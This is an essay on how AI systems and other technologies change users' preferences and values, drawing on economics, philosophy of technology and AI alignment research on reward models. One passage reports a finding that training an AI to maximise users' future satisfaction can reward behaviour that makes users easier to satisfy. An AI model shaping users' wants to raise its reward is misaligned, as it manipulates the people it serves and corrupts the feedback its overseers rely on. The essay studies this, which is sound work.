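# How powerful tools change what their users want, and what that means for AI alignment

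## What it means for a tool to change what people want

People usually take up a tool to get something they already want, but using it can also change what they want, even if nobody intends it to. Economists and philosophers call this preference change. It matters particularly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, because a system that changes its users' wants also changes the standard by which they judge it.

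Ruth, a hypothetical user, would rather talk to her friend Tom about personal matters than to a machine. Tom is often busy, so in the evenings she starts typing to an AI system such as ChatGPT. A month later she prefers the AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in a 28-day trial, which ended with more people choosing an AI for personal matters and fewer choosing a human. Preferences shifted in a similar way after a single five-minute conversation. But a friend like Tom may be harder to displace than these results suggest, because the human option was a stranger in the short experiments and just "a human" in the month-long trial, and people only reported their preferences in a survey.

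### Four things that may have happened

Ruth may want exactly what she wanted before. She always liked Tom best when he had an hour to spare, and at two in the morning she always wished for something that did not involve waking him. The AI gives her a new capability, meaning something she could not do before or could do only with much more difficulty. With the same wants and more options, she now often does best by choosing the AI.

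Or she may have a new belief. Some preferences are derived, meaning that a person prefers a thing as a means to something else, and the preference changes when her beliefs about its effects change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well drop the preference if she stops thinking so. Ruth wants comfort and sensible advice. She expected canned phrases from the AI, got something better, and now ranks it higher as a way to get the same things.

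There is decent evidence that beliefs of this kind change. Before any conversation, participants in a study by Shi and colleagues expected more emotional support from a human and less judgement from an AI. The difference in expected support best predicted which partner they chose, with expected judgement close behind. The experimenters assigned partners at random, so some people who had asked for a human got an AI. After five minutes, these people rated the AI's support about as highly as the people who had asked for an AI had expected to. The conversations also affected later choices. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% picked an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

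A third possibility is that Ruth has come to like talking to the AI for its own sake, much as some people enjoy keeping a diary. That would be a new basic preference, one that does not depend on a belief about what talking to the AI leads to. In that case, she would carry on even if she became convinced that it did her no good.

Finally, Ruth's idea of good support may have changed. She used to think a good confidant knows you well and sometimes tells you that you are wrong. Now she thinks a good confidant answers at once, never gets tired and never judges. This is a change in a value, a lasting standard by which a person judges many choices. The term "value change" covers new basic preferences and new standards, but not new options or new beliefs, however much these alter what a person does.

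Several of these can happen together, and one can lead to another. Ruth might try the AI only because Tom is asleep, find it better than she expected, grow fond of it, and end up measuring Tom against it. An observer who sees only that she types more and phones less cannot tell which of these changes have happened.

### Telling them apart

To help tell whether an AI has changed what people want, one can check whether the change remains after taking away the AI, after correcting the belief that might be behind the preference, or in choices that don't involve the AI.

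| What changed | Take the AI away | Correct the belief | Look at choices without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's options | She goes back to Tom as before | There is nothing to correct, since her opinion of the AI is the same as ever | No change |
| A belief about the AI | She goes back to Tom, but thinks she has lost a useful adviser | Her preference for the AI goes | No change |
| A basic preference | She misses the conversations themselves | Her preference stays | Little change |
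| A value | She goes back to Tom and finds him lacking | Her preference stays | She judges relatives and doctors by the new standard |

The table describes clear-cut cases, and each observation can mislead. Suppose Ruth loses access to the AI and does not go back to Tom. That looks like a change in her wants, but Tom may have stopped ringing after a month of short answers, in which case she has fewer options but her wants haven't changed. Conversely, her wants may have changed even if she does go back to Tom. She may return only because nobody else is there, and would drop him again as soon as the AI came back.

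Correcting a belief works best when the belief is false. If Ruth thinks her conversations are private and then learns that the company's staff can read them, we can learn a lot from her reaction about why she liked the AI. But her new belief that the AI gives decent advice may well be true. If so, her preference is still derived, and the question is what she would prefer if she stopped believing it.

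Information can also set off a change in what someone wants without being the reason for it. Imagine that Ruth hears that Tom has passed on one of her secrets. She stops enjoying confiding in anyone, even people she knows to be discreet. Later she learns that Tom never told anyone, but she still doesn't enjoy confiding in people. Her preference changed because of a belief but no longer depends on it, so this counts as a change in a basic preference.

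Choices without the AI are the most informative of the three, I think, for a reason that comes from the logic of rankings.

Suppose that Ruth at first ranked Tom above her sister and her sister above the AI, and that she now ranks the AI above Tom. Knowing that two items have swapped places does not settle where a third belongs, a problem that an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a person who tires of a favourite mustard. Ruth's new order may be AI, Tom, sister, in which case only the AI has moved, or AI, sister, Tom, in which case Tom has also fallen below her sister. The choice between Tom and her sister does not involve the AI, so a reversal there suggests that the month has changed how Ruth judges people.

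It only suggests this, because Tom may have behaved badly that month. A before-and-after comparison needs a no-tool baseline, an estimate of how Ruth's preferences would have developed without the AI. Nobody can observe that for one person, but experimenters can approximate it by randomly assigning people to different conditions, as Shi and colleagues did. Their random assignment is good evidence that the conversation caused the shift in choices. It doesn't show which kind of shift it was, because beliefs and choices moved together and the experimenters did not then reverse the beliefs.

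### Change that nobody intends

Persuasion and manipulation also change what people want, but they do so deliberately. Someone who persuades Ruth gives her reasons she can examine, while someone who manipulates her gets around her judgement, for instance by playing on her loneliness or hiding what the conversation is for. When the change is unintended, nobody sets out to change her mind. Ruth asks for a patient listener, the AI does what she asks, and having one for a month changes her.

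Even short experiments can change what people want. Shi and colleagues told both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic throughout. The instruction included nothing about winning people over to AI, but people who talked to an AI still became more likely to choose one. A tool can therefore change preferences while doing exactly what its user or designer tells it to do, and checking that it obeys will not reveal the change.

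Some changes in what users want are hard to classify as either intended or accidental. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that training a system to maximise users' future satisfaction can favour behaviour that makes users easier to satisfy. Developers may not intend this change, but it is more than an accident of use because the training rewarded the behaviour that produced it.

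### Why alignment methods assume a fixed target

Carroll and colleagues describe the goal of alignment as making AI systems act according to our preferences, in a broad sense. To train a system towards that goal, developers need a stand-in for those preferences. They usually use a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that people like more.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the most prominent alignment method at the time. Developers first collect people's stated preferences, such as which of two answers is better, and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

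To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. A common one is Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the value she can expect from it, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the better option. The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that U does not change over time.

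Suppose a developer fits this formula to Ruth's whole month. She chose Tom every time in the first two weeks and the AI every time in the last two, with the same number of choices in each half. The best-fitting U gives Tom and the AI the same value, so Ruth appears to have no preference when in fact she changed her mind. In practice, developers mostly fit reward models to many people's judgements of particular answers rather than to one user's month, but those models still have a fixed target.

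Treating preferences as static is often a harmless simplification. If Ruth asks for a train timetable, what she wants will not change before the answer arrives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the simplification is reasonable when people use a system over fairly short periods and their dealings with it can be separated from their wider social life. Neither condition holds for the month Ruth spent confiding in the system.

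### Two disputes

People disagree about whether values really change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in information, prices and income, can explain much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction and fashion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four arguments that preferences do change, including that most people remember their own preferences changing and that notions such as refining one's taste make little sense if preferences are fixed.

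Ruth's enjoyment of the AI is consistent with both positions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that when people discover what they find pleasant, the things they value for their own sake may change. A follower of Stigler and Becker can answer that Ruth always wanted pleasant conversation and has merely learned where to find it. That answer is harder to defend if she has also reversed her ranking of Tom and her sister, because she has learned nothing new about either of them.

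If values do change, people also disagree about whether a person's earlier or later judgment should count. Ruth might tell the AI in the first week to send her to Tom whenever she leans on it too much, then tell it in the fifth week to forget the rule. Carroll and colleagues, whose formal model lets the reward function change, use a similar example in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore this and help her order fast food. It is unclear which of Alice's requests the assistant should follow.

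Philosophers who follow David Hume would say that Ruth is not mistaken either before or after the change, because reason can find fault with a derived preference that rests on a false belief but not with a basic one. Their critics, as an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, often appeal to preferences about preferences, such as those of an addict who would prefer not to want to smoke. If Ruth wishes in the fifth week that she still preferred Tom, her present wishes give the AI a reason to keep to the old rule. If she is glad of the change, only her earlier wishes support the rule.

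In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli discuss how a person can decide rationally when their own preferences might change. But the developers of Ruth's AI have to decide on her behalf, before they know what she will come to want.

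## The view that tools change options and beliefs, not basic preferences

The developers' decision would be much easier if Ruth's basic preferences had never changed. Perhaps the AI gave her a new option and corrected her low opinion of machines, and those two changes explain everything she did that month. Most people see ordinary tools this way, as means to ends their users already had. A drill doesn't make anyone want holes, and someone who buys a car to visit her mother already wanted to see her.

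Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, usually makes the same assumption. Dietrich and List explain in *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) that in standard models, a rational person's fundamental preferences are fixed, and she revises her view of particular options only as she learns more about them. The trial by Shi and colleagues fits this view well, since people got more support from the AI than they expected.

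New information doesn't explain well, though, why people like some things more the longer they use them. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall thought that the more good music a person hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he attributed this to a change in the person. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave a different explanation, which is still the best argument that basic preferences don't change.

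### How practice makes enjoyment cheaper

Stigler and Becker start from the idea that people don't want goods for their own sake. They use goods, time and skill to produce the things they do want, such as health, enjoyment or social standing:

U = U(Z₁, ..., Zₙ)

Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, consumption capital)

Each Z is one of the things a person basically wants, and U measures how well off she is with given amounts of them. Consumption capital is the skill and experience she has gained from past use. The more of this capital she has for music, the more she enjoys each hour of listening.

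A unit of musical enjoyment has an effective price even though nobody sells it. Economists call this a shadow price. Suppose that an hour of Ruth's time is worth £20. As a novice, she gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour of music, so a unit costs her £20. After a year of practice, she gets two units from an hour, so a unit costs her £10. She may now listen more for the same reason that she might drink more coffee if its price halved.

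To see how her listening can grow while U stays the same, take the formula

U = 4√M + L

where M is her units of musical enjoyment in a week and L is the hours she has left for other things. She listens until one more hour of music would add no more to U than an hour of anything else. As a novice she reaches that point at 4 hours a week. Once each hour yields two units, she reaches it at 8 hours. Her listening has doubled and her enjoyment has gone from 4 units to 16, with no change in the formula.

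Practice doesn't always increase use. If the formula had 4 ln M in place of 4√M, she would stay at 4 hours and enjoy them twice as much. Stigler and Becker's general result is that hours are more likely to rise with practice when demand for the enjoyment rises sharply as each unit of it takes less time to produce. They also treat some of a beginner's listening as an investment, because it makes her later hours more rewarding. Someone with few years left has less reason to make that investment.

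Heroin has the opposite effect from music. Past use reduces the user's consumption capital, so each dose produces less euphoria and the same amount of euphoria costs more. A user who won't settle for much less euphoria takes more and more heroin while getting less euphoria. Stigler and Becker call heroin a harmful addiction and music a beneficial one, but they assume that tastes stay constant in both cases.

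### Applying the model to a new tool

In the first week, Ruth writes short, stiff messages to the AI and gets generic answers. By the fourth, she has learned to describe the whole quarrel before asking what to do about it, and she knows which advice to ignore. If an evening of typing used to give her one unit of comfort and now gives her two, she can get the same comfort from the AI in half the time, while getting comfort from Tom takes as long as before. She may also be getting out of practice at confiding in Tom, which would make comfort from him harder to get. An observer would think she was growing fonder of the AI, although she still wants the same thing, which is comfort.

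The model can also explain differences between generations. Teenagers could take to AI faster than their grandparents even if both want the same things, because the grandparents have spent decades learning other ways to get advice and have less time left to benefit from a new skill.

This view can also explain social pressure. Stigler and Becker treat social distinction as scarce, so when one person gains it, others generally lose some. Once Ruth's colleagues start handing in reports polished by an AI, she has to do the same to keep her standing at work, even if she cares no more about it than she did before.

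One of their predictions could help a developer tell good dependence from bad. They argue that a price rise should cut the use of beneficially addictive goods a lot and the use of harmfully addictive ones only a little. So if heavy users of an AI barely cut back when the subscription price goes up, they may need more and more of it for the same comfort. This would be a rough test, because some heavy users may be rich and others may have nobody else to talk to.

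### Whether anything could count against it

Consumption capital can explain both increases and decreases in use. If Ruth uses the AI more, a proponent can say she gained capital. If she uses it less, the proponent can say she lost some, or gained so much that she needs fewer hours. Nobody can observe the capital directly, so critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against the theory.

In the music example, the practised listener's formula is 4√(2t) + L, where t is her hours of listening. This equals 5.66√t + L, rounded to two decimal places. One economist can therefore say that her taste is constant and her skill has doubled, while another can say that her skill is constant and her taste for an hour of music has risen from 4 to 5.66. Both will predict that she listens for 8 hours a week, so they couldn't use records of her listening time to determine which of them is right.

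Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They argue that an economist can explain any behaviour by appealing to changed tastes, whereas an explanation based on prices and incomes has to fit the rule that people buy less of a thing as its price rises. That's a good reason to look for a change in price before concluding that tastes have changed. The argument is less informative about Ruth, because an assumption can be useful for predicting demand and still be false of a particular person.

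A better defence is to measure the skill separately. A researcher could test whether practised listeners can tell two performances of a piece apart. She could also have strangers send the AI Ruth's early and late messages and check whether the late ones get better advice. If Ruth's use had doubled but her skill had not improved, it would be hard to defend skill as the explanation.

Even with a good measure of skill, the prices users face can depend on their tastes. An evening with the AI may give Ruth both comfort and amusement, and how much of the evening's cost belongs to the comfort depends on how much she wants the amusement. Two users with identical skills and different tastes would then face different prices for comfort. An economist who used those prices to explain their behaviour would be relying on the differences in taste he meant to exclude.

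### What work does to people

*Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) surveys evidence that markets, workplaces and schools shape what people want. Bowles distinguishes changed preferences from changed incentives. He argues that if an institution has changed someone's preferences, the new preferences should help explain what the person does in situations quite unlike the one that produced them.

Some of his best evidence concerns jobs. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his collaborators surveyed employed men in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that those who made their own decisions at work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in bringing up children. Because independent-minded men may choose independent jobs, Kohn's group used data that followed people over time to estimate the influence in each direction, and still found that the job affected the man.

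Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, a period of much experimentation with job design. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. The pattern was statistically significant in eight of the nine groups he examined. The study is closely relevant here because new tools often redesign jobs.

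A follower of Stigler and Becker can explain these results by skill and belief. Someone who runs meetings all day gets better at it, so a political meeting takes him less effort. A father who has watched independent colleagues win promotion may teach his children independence because he thinks it will help them succeed, which makes his preference for independence a derived one. Nothing in Bowles's account of the studies rules this out, and Bowles himself says that few of the effects he describes have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

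Skill is a less natural explanation for the results of an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, also in Bowles's survey. Groups of five people decided how much to contribute to a common pot. Some groups started with the standard rules, under which each person did best by contributing nothing, and others with modified rules that made it best to contribute as much as possible. After eight rounds, every group played seven more under the standard rules. Among the groups allowed to talk, people who had started with the modified rules now contributed significantly less than those who had started with the standard ones, and they reported that fairness guided them less.

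These people may have expected less from one another. Or moral reasoning may be a skill they had less chance to practise, which is close to Frohlich and Oppenheimer's own explanation of the result. But if caring about fairness counts as a skill, it's hard to see what would still count as a basic preference.

Market experiments are easier to reconcile with this view. People behave more selfishly in anonymous, competitive settings, but Bowles thinks these settings may bring out selfishness that people already have. *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005) reports that, in a later experiment, market competition encouraged opportunism and the market itself made participants care less about others. This would show a change in basic preferences only if the loss of concern lasted after people left the market.

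### Ends that people come to reject

A man might buy a running watch because he loves running in the woods. A year later, he runs laps of a car park, where the ground is flat and the signal is better, and he thinks of his mornings in the woods as wasted training. He seems to have given up the goal he bought the watch for.

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that what people want does sometimes change fundamentally, even when they have learned nothing new about what they already wanted. Dietrich and List offer a model of how this could happen. Every option has many features, and only some of them motivate a given person. The man's runs always had a pace as well as scenery, but pace didn't motivate him until he could see it on his wrist. His preferences change because a different feature now motivates him, even if he has learned nothing new about running.

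A follower of Stigler and Becker would say that the man with the watch always wanted a sense of achievement, and that the watch made this easier to get by showing him his progress. That's plausible if he would always have enjoyed beating his times, had he been able to measure them. It's harder to believe if he now looks down on what he used to love. The follower could still say that the man always wanted to spend his mornings in ways he approved of, and that only what he approves of has changed. This keeps U constant, but the objection was about a change in what he approves of.

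### If the view is right

For alignment, the great attraction of the view is a target that doesn't move. When a developer fitted the standard choice formula to Ruth's month, she appeared to have no preference between Tom and the AI. The developer could repair it by adding her skill, S:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(Z(c, S))])

Here Z(c, S) is what she gets from choice c given S, her skill that week, and E is her expectation given her beliefs at the time. Her switch to the AI now shows up as a change in S or in her expectations, and U can stay the same all month.

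It would then be enough for the AI to serve the preferences Ruth would have if she were fully informed. If she confides in it only because she wrongly thinks that nobody else can read the conversation, it should act on what she would want if she knew. When her instructions in the first and fifth weeks conflict, it should follow the ones she would give if she knew the facts. Hargreaves Heap (2024) argues in *What to Do about Preference Change?* that changing preferences make it hard for economists to explain or recommend anything. Anyone who accepts the informed-preference standard on these grounds avoids this difficulty, because they hold that basic preferences never change.

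Even then, the standard has limits. A novice may know everything about the rewards of opera and still get only one unit of enjoyment from tonight's performance, because enjoying opera also takes skill. Ruth could become skilled at confiding in an AI or in people, and the AI's behaviour will partly determine which. In principle, a fully informed Ruth would pick whichever path gave her the better life as measured by U, but nobody could work out which path that was in the first week.

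The view is also very permissive. Stigler and Becker say that a heroin user who accurately foresees the harm and takes the drug anyway is better off than if somebody had stopped him. By the same reasoning, an AI that leaves Ruth with no friends has served her well if she foresaw that and chose it. Many people will reject that conclusion, though some may do so because they doubt she could have foreseen it.

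The standard also considers only the user. Bowles points out that people's preferences harm and benefit others in ways that no contract covers. Tom, for example, never agreed to lose a friend. Competition for standing creates a similar problem. Every job applicant may want an AI to polish her application, fully understanding what it does, but if they all use one, none gains an advantage and they have all paid for it.

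### What would refute it

A fair test of this view would give a tool to randomly chosen people for several months and compare them with people who did not get it. The experimenters would measure everyone's relevant skills, correct any false beliefs, take the tool away and then offer choices unrelated to it. If the former users chose differently from the other group despite having the same skills, beliefs and options, the view would be false for that tool.

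Following users after they stop using the tool would help to separate the explanations. Skills usually fade without practice, so consumption capital would explain the new preferences well if they faded at the same rate as the skills, but poorly if they remained after the skills were gone. When Bowles wrote, nobody knew how long such traits last once people leave the setting that produced them. Research on the plough addresses a version of the same question over a period of centuries. Defenders of the view would also have to name the skill before the trial starts, since afterwards they could always think of one that nobody had measured.

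## The view that tools reshape values, and the ways they do it

Several philosophers of technology think that people often pick up a tool for one purpose and, by using it, come to care about things that didn't matter to them before. In Stigler and Becker's account, by contrast, a listener already wants musical enjoyment before her first concert, and practice only helps her get more of it from the same amount of listening.

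In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner rejected the ordinary view of tools, in which someone starts with an end, chooses a tool, uses it, and judges the result by that original end. He thought people seldom used tools this way, particularly in societies that run on large technical systems. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek uses the term technological mediation for a similar idea about everyday devices. A tool in use comes between a person and the world, and so affects both what she can do and how she understands what she sees.

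Philosophers call the result technomoral change, a change in moral beliefs and practices in which a technology plays a part. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) describes how it usually happens. People follow most moral rules out of habit. A new technology makes a habit questionable, people argue about it, and the argument may end in a new habit that they follow just as unthinkingly. When Swierstra was young, a polite host offered his guests cigarettes. X-rays and computer analysis then linked smoking to cancer, and a host who offered cigarettes today would shock people.

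The host's values may not have changed. He always wanted to treat his guests well, and he learned that cigarettes would harm them. Technomoral change is therefore a broader term than value change, and a follower of Stigler and Becker could accept many examples of it. To show that tools change values, the philosophers need cases that new information alone can't explain.

### Six mechanisms and one phone

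In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra list six ways technology changes morality. Two concern the decisions people face, three concern relationships and one concerns perception. The mobile phone is an example of all six. Suppose Tom bought his first one in 1999 so that he could ring a garage if his car broke down.

The phone gives Tom new options, such as calling Ruth from a train, but it also takes away the option of being out of reach without blame. When his only phone was in the hall, people accepted that he missed calls while he was out. Now he has to explain himself if he doesn't answer. Danaher and Sætra point out that a new ability can remove an old excuse, and that people then start to judge morally what used to be beyond anyone's control.

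Swierstra explains the step from ability to duty by reversing the principle that "ought" implies "can". A woman who can't swim has no duty to jump in after a drowning man, but she may have one once she learns, because only her inability had excused her. In the same way, being able to answer gives Tom a duty to answer, or at least to have a reason for not answering.

A new duty doesn't require a new value, though. The swimmer always thought people should save others when they can. Tom always thought a decent man tells his friends when he is running late, if he can. His values have changed only if he has begun to care about being reachable for its own sake, so that he thinks less of a friend who leaves her phone at home on a day when nobody needed her.

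The phone also changes how hard it is to do things that were already possible. Tom could always cancel dinner with Ruth, but he used to have to ring her and hear her disappointment. Now he sends a text. Danaher and Sætra describe many moral rules as ways of making it harder to let other people down, so a technology that makes it easier weakens the rule. One of their examples is politeness, which people abandon more readily when they can comment anonymously. The phone can also make things harder, as when a girl in a strict religious community who once broke its rules among friends now has to worry about who has a camera.

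If cancelling becomes easier, keeping his word could come to matter less to Tom. Swierstra compares morality to a force field, in which people hold much the same values and differ mainly in how strongly each one pulls. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has a similar and influential theory, which the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel explains in *Understanding value change* (2022). Schwartz thinks that everyone shares ten basic values and that only their relative importance can change. But Tom would cancel more often when it was easier even if keeping his word mattered to him as much as ever. If he now cancelled just as lightly face to face, that would be better evidence that his values had changed.

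The third item on the list is new relationships. Tom's phone lets him keep up with a cousin in Australia and with strangers who restore the same make of car, and he has to work out what he owes them. If he decides that he shouldn't stop replying to one of the strangers without a word, as he never would with a neighbour, he has extended an old rule to new people. If he gets used to friendships that consist mostly of messages, he may start to think of friendship as steady contact rather than time together, which would be a new standard. Some of the new partners may not be human, as Ruth found. Danaher has argued that relationships with robots can have the same kind of value as human ones, while Sætra thinks that even a loving relationship with a robot would be deficient, because it would rest on power, convenience and control.

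A phone changes what people in existing relationships expect of one another. Tom's manager learns that he can read email on a Saturday, and after a few Saturdays she expects him to. At first she is only predicting what Tom will do, but the expectation becomes a moral one when she blames him for a late reply and he feels guilty about it. Danaher and Sætra mention that some people resist this expectation by adding a line to their emails saying that they expect no answer outside office hours, and that some countries have restricted work emails outside those hours by law.

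Phones also affect the balance of power. Tom can film a police officer who mistreats someone, and a government can use his phone to watch him. Danaher and Sætra take their best example from the sociologist Stephen Barley's study of American car dealers. In the showroom, salespeople often lied and hurried customers into buying. Once customers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up, salespeople dealt with them more honestly. This is a change in values if people come to think that sellers owe buyers openness. But the salespeople's own values may not have changed, since they would also have become more honest if lying had merely stopped winning sales.

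The last mechanism is perception. Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan, which shows a foetus as separate from its mother and measures its health. Expectant parents may begin to see the foetus as a patient, and having a child as a choice they have to make. Their existing beliefs also affect what they see. A scan may confirm one viewer's belief that the foetus is a child with a right to protection, while another viewer may see a patient whose birth the parents could prevent for its own benefit.

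Tom used to go to concerts for the music. Now he spends the evening looking for a good thirty seconds to film, and a concert he can't share seems a bit of a waste. Danaher and Sætra suggest that smartphones have led people to see their experiences as material to capture and show. Of the six mechanisms, this is the hardest to explain by prices and information. Tom knows as much about concerts as he did before, but a different feature of them now motivates him, as in Dietrich and List's model.

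### Words, speed and step counts

A technology can change what a moral word covers, though Danaher and Sætra mention concepts only in passing, under perception. The usual example is brain death, a concept that doctors adopted after ventilators and transplants had made the old definition of death awkward. Drawing on the literature about technomoral change, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) makes the general point that technologies force people to reinterpret what privacy, security or life is, sometimes without much public debate.

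This process, which we can call conceptual mediation, makes value change harder to detect. Suppose that in 1999 Tom called someone a close friend if they spent weekends together, and today he means someone who replies to messages within the hour. A survey that asked him then and now how much he valued close friendship could get the same answer, even though what he wants has changed.

Winner describes a different process, which he calls reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. Speed and efficiency are sensible standards for a machine, but people who work with machines all day begin to admire speed for its own sake and to apply it as a standard where they would once have thought it out of place. Winner's example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which promised more words per minute and better comprehension. He contrasts this with Nietzsche's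 advice that readers go for a walk and think about what they had read.

Winner finds two explanations in the literature. In one, the habits that people need at work take over the rest of their personality. In the other, institutions arrange decisions so that only arguments about efficiency have any effect. The second can happen even if nobody's wants have changed. For example, a head teacher who loves slow reading may only be able to defend the reading programme with the higher scores to her governors.

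The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term value capture for cases in which a simple measure replaces a richer value. One example is the man who bought a running watch and ended up doing laps of a car park. Another is Tom, who began tracking his steps on his phone because he wanted to be healthy. At eleven at night he is pacing the hall to reach 10,000. His wish to reach that number may still be a derived preference, if he thinks the last 800 steps will do him more good than an early night. If he learns that the sleep would be better for him and keeps pacing, he has started to want the number for its own sake.

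In an earlier paper on truth and trust, *Technology and moral change* (2022), Danaher and Sætra describe four ways a technology can affect a value. It can change how hard or rewarding the value is to pursue, offer a substitute for it, make it seem scarcer or more abundant, or weaken the people who used to protect it. For example, fake videos and the volume of online material make it harder to find out what is true. Some people may then settle for reassurance or for loyalty to their own side, while others may value truth more because it has become rare. Journalists who used to check facts lose influence, and experts who can detect fakes may gain it.

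A tool can substitute for trust. Suppose Ruth used to take Tom's word for it when he said he was on his way. Now they share their locations, and she checks the map instead. The map is more reliable than his word, so she has less need to rely on what he says. Whether she also values trust less will become clear only when the map isn't working.

### How one person's habit becomes another's duty

Values also belong to groups, and a group can hold a person to a standard he doesn't share. Van de Poel separates what people personally believe to be good from what they believe others believe to be good. Beliefs about what others think can sustain a norm that few people personally support. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls this pluralistic ignorance. She cites surveys in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso that found low personal support for female genital cutting even though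 the practice was widespread. People went along with it because they thought everyone else approved and would punish them if they refused.

Something similar could happen with evening messages in Tom's office, where ten people work. Dana enjoys answering at night and will do so whatever the others do. The other nine would rather wait until morning, but each would be embarrassed not to answer once enough colleagues do. One gives in when one colleague answers, another when two do, and so on up to the last, who gives in when all nine others do. Dana's first reply leads a second person to answer, then a third, and soon all ten answer at night.

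If the colleague who gives in after one person answers were replaced by somebody who holds out until two have, Dana would answer, nobody would follow, and the office would stay quiet. The two offices have the same phones and nine of the same ten people, but only one has the norm. Van de Poel recommends explaining social change this way. A new technology changes each person's situation, people respond in ways that make sense to them, and their responses add up to something that few of them may have wanted.

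The norm then reaches people who never chose the tool. Suppose Ellen, who has never owned a mobile phone, joins the office. In 1995 she would not have had to explain this, but her new colleagues find her difficult. Swierstra describes the same pressure on prospective parents. Once doctors can test embryos for a serious condition, parents who decline the test have made a choice, and others may ask them to justify it, though their grandparents would have called the outcome fate. According to the lecture notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, Winner has compared adopting a technology to signing a contract before learning its terms. The terms also bind people like Ellen, who never adopted the technology.

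At this stage, the nine reluctant colleagues have changed their behaviour and their beliefs about one another, but not necessarily their values. Danaher and Sætra look for moral language and moral emotions, such as guilt and blame, as evidence that a shared practice has become part of a group's morality. Tom's guilt is stronger evidence of this if he feels it about a message he knows nobody will miss than if he is only worried about what his manager will say.

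The next generation may come to believe in a practice that their parents only went along with. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society's values change largely as younger people replace older ones. On that account, Tom could answer messages at night for thirty years without thinking it right, while his daughter grows up believing that considerate people reply. Van de Poel also cites research in which adults' values changed after they migrated, studied or used a new technology, so Tom may come to believe it too.

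A population's values can change without anyone changing their mind. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) formally models AI systems that keep to moral constraints, in a population that includes selfish people and people who cooperate when they expect others to. These systems at first help sustain cooperation, but they also give selfish people a material advantage, so the selfish share of the population grows. With fewer cooperators, there is less demand for moral AI. In the basic version of the model, demand eventually disappears. It can survive in one extension, where both kinds of people use moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained. The model shows that this feedback is possible, but not how strong it would be in a real society.

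### Which way, and by how much

Danaher and Sætra likewise describe how a technology could change morality without estimating how many people would change, how far or how fast. They say they don't mean to rank the mechanisms or claim that their list is complete.

Even the direction of the change is often uncertain. When truth becomes harder to find, people may care about it less or more. Some researchers think washing machines saved women enough time to take jobs outside the home, while others think the machines raised standards of cleanliness and so kept women washing. Swierstra describes a capsule that lets a bride appear to be a virgin on her wedding night. It helps women escape a traditional norm, but it may also help the norm survive, because nobody has to challenge it openly. Critics object that consumption capital explains a rise and a fall equally well, and they can make the same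 objection to these mechanisms.

Someone planning a study can still use the list to decide what to measure. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), a paper on running experiments about technologies that don't exist yet, recommends basing scenarios on it. The paper also praises the Moral Machine, a project that collected 40 million decisions about how fully autonomous vehicles should behave. Those decisions show what people think of a technology before they have lived with it. To learn whether living with it changes them, researchers would have to ask the same people again afterwards.

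A follower of Stigler and Becker has a more basic objection. Most of the mechanisms begin with a change in people's options, the drawbacks of those options, or what other people will do, and even the sixth often begins with new information. If Tom answers at night because not answering now has worse consequences for him, economists can explain that without assuming his values have changed.

To answer this objection, the philosophers need a case where the phone makes no difference. Suppose Tom and some friends spend a week in a valley with no signal. One of them goes for a long walk without saying when she will be back. She comes to no harm, and nobody has any reason to worry. Tom would not have minded in 1998, but now he finds it inconsiderate. Neither of them could have used a phone, so the ease of calling can't explain his annoyance. Unless he has simply become more anxious, he has a new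 standard for how friends should behave. This is the kind of evidence Bowles asked for.

Van de Poel proposes treating values as beliefs about what is good, which people can have good reason to revise after experience with a new technology. Tom's new standard would then be a new belief, but that wouldn't prove Stigler and Becker right, because the beliefs in their account are about what an option leads to. Tom's belief that a good friend is a reachable friend is about what to want from a friend, and he could hold it or drop it without changing his mind about any effect of phones.

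### Whether the phone decides

Anyone who says that phones create duties may be accused of technological determinism. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) defines this as the view that a given technology brings about certain changes whatever the context, and notes that social scientists largely reject it. A softer version accepts that context affects the outcome but still holds that the technology has causal power of its own.

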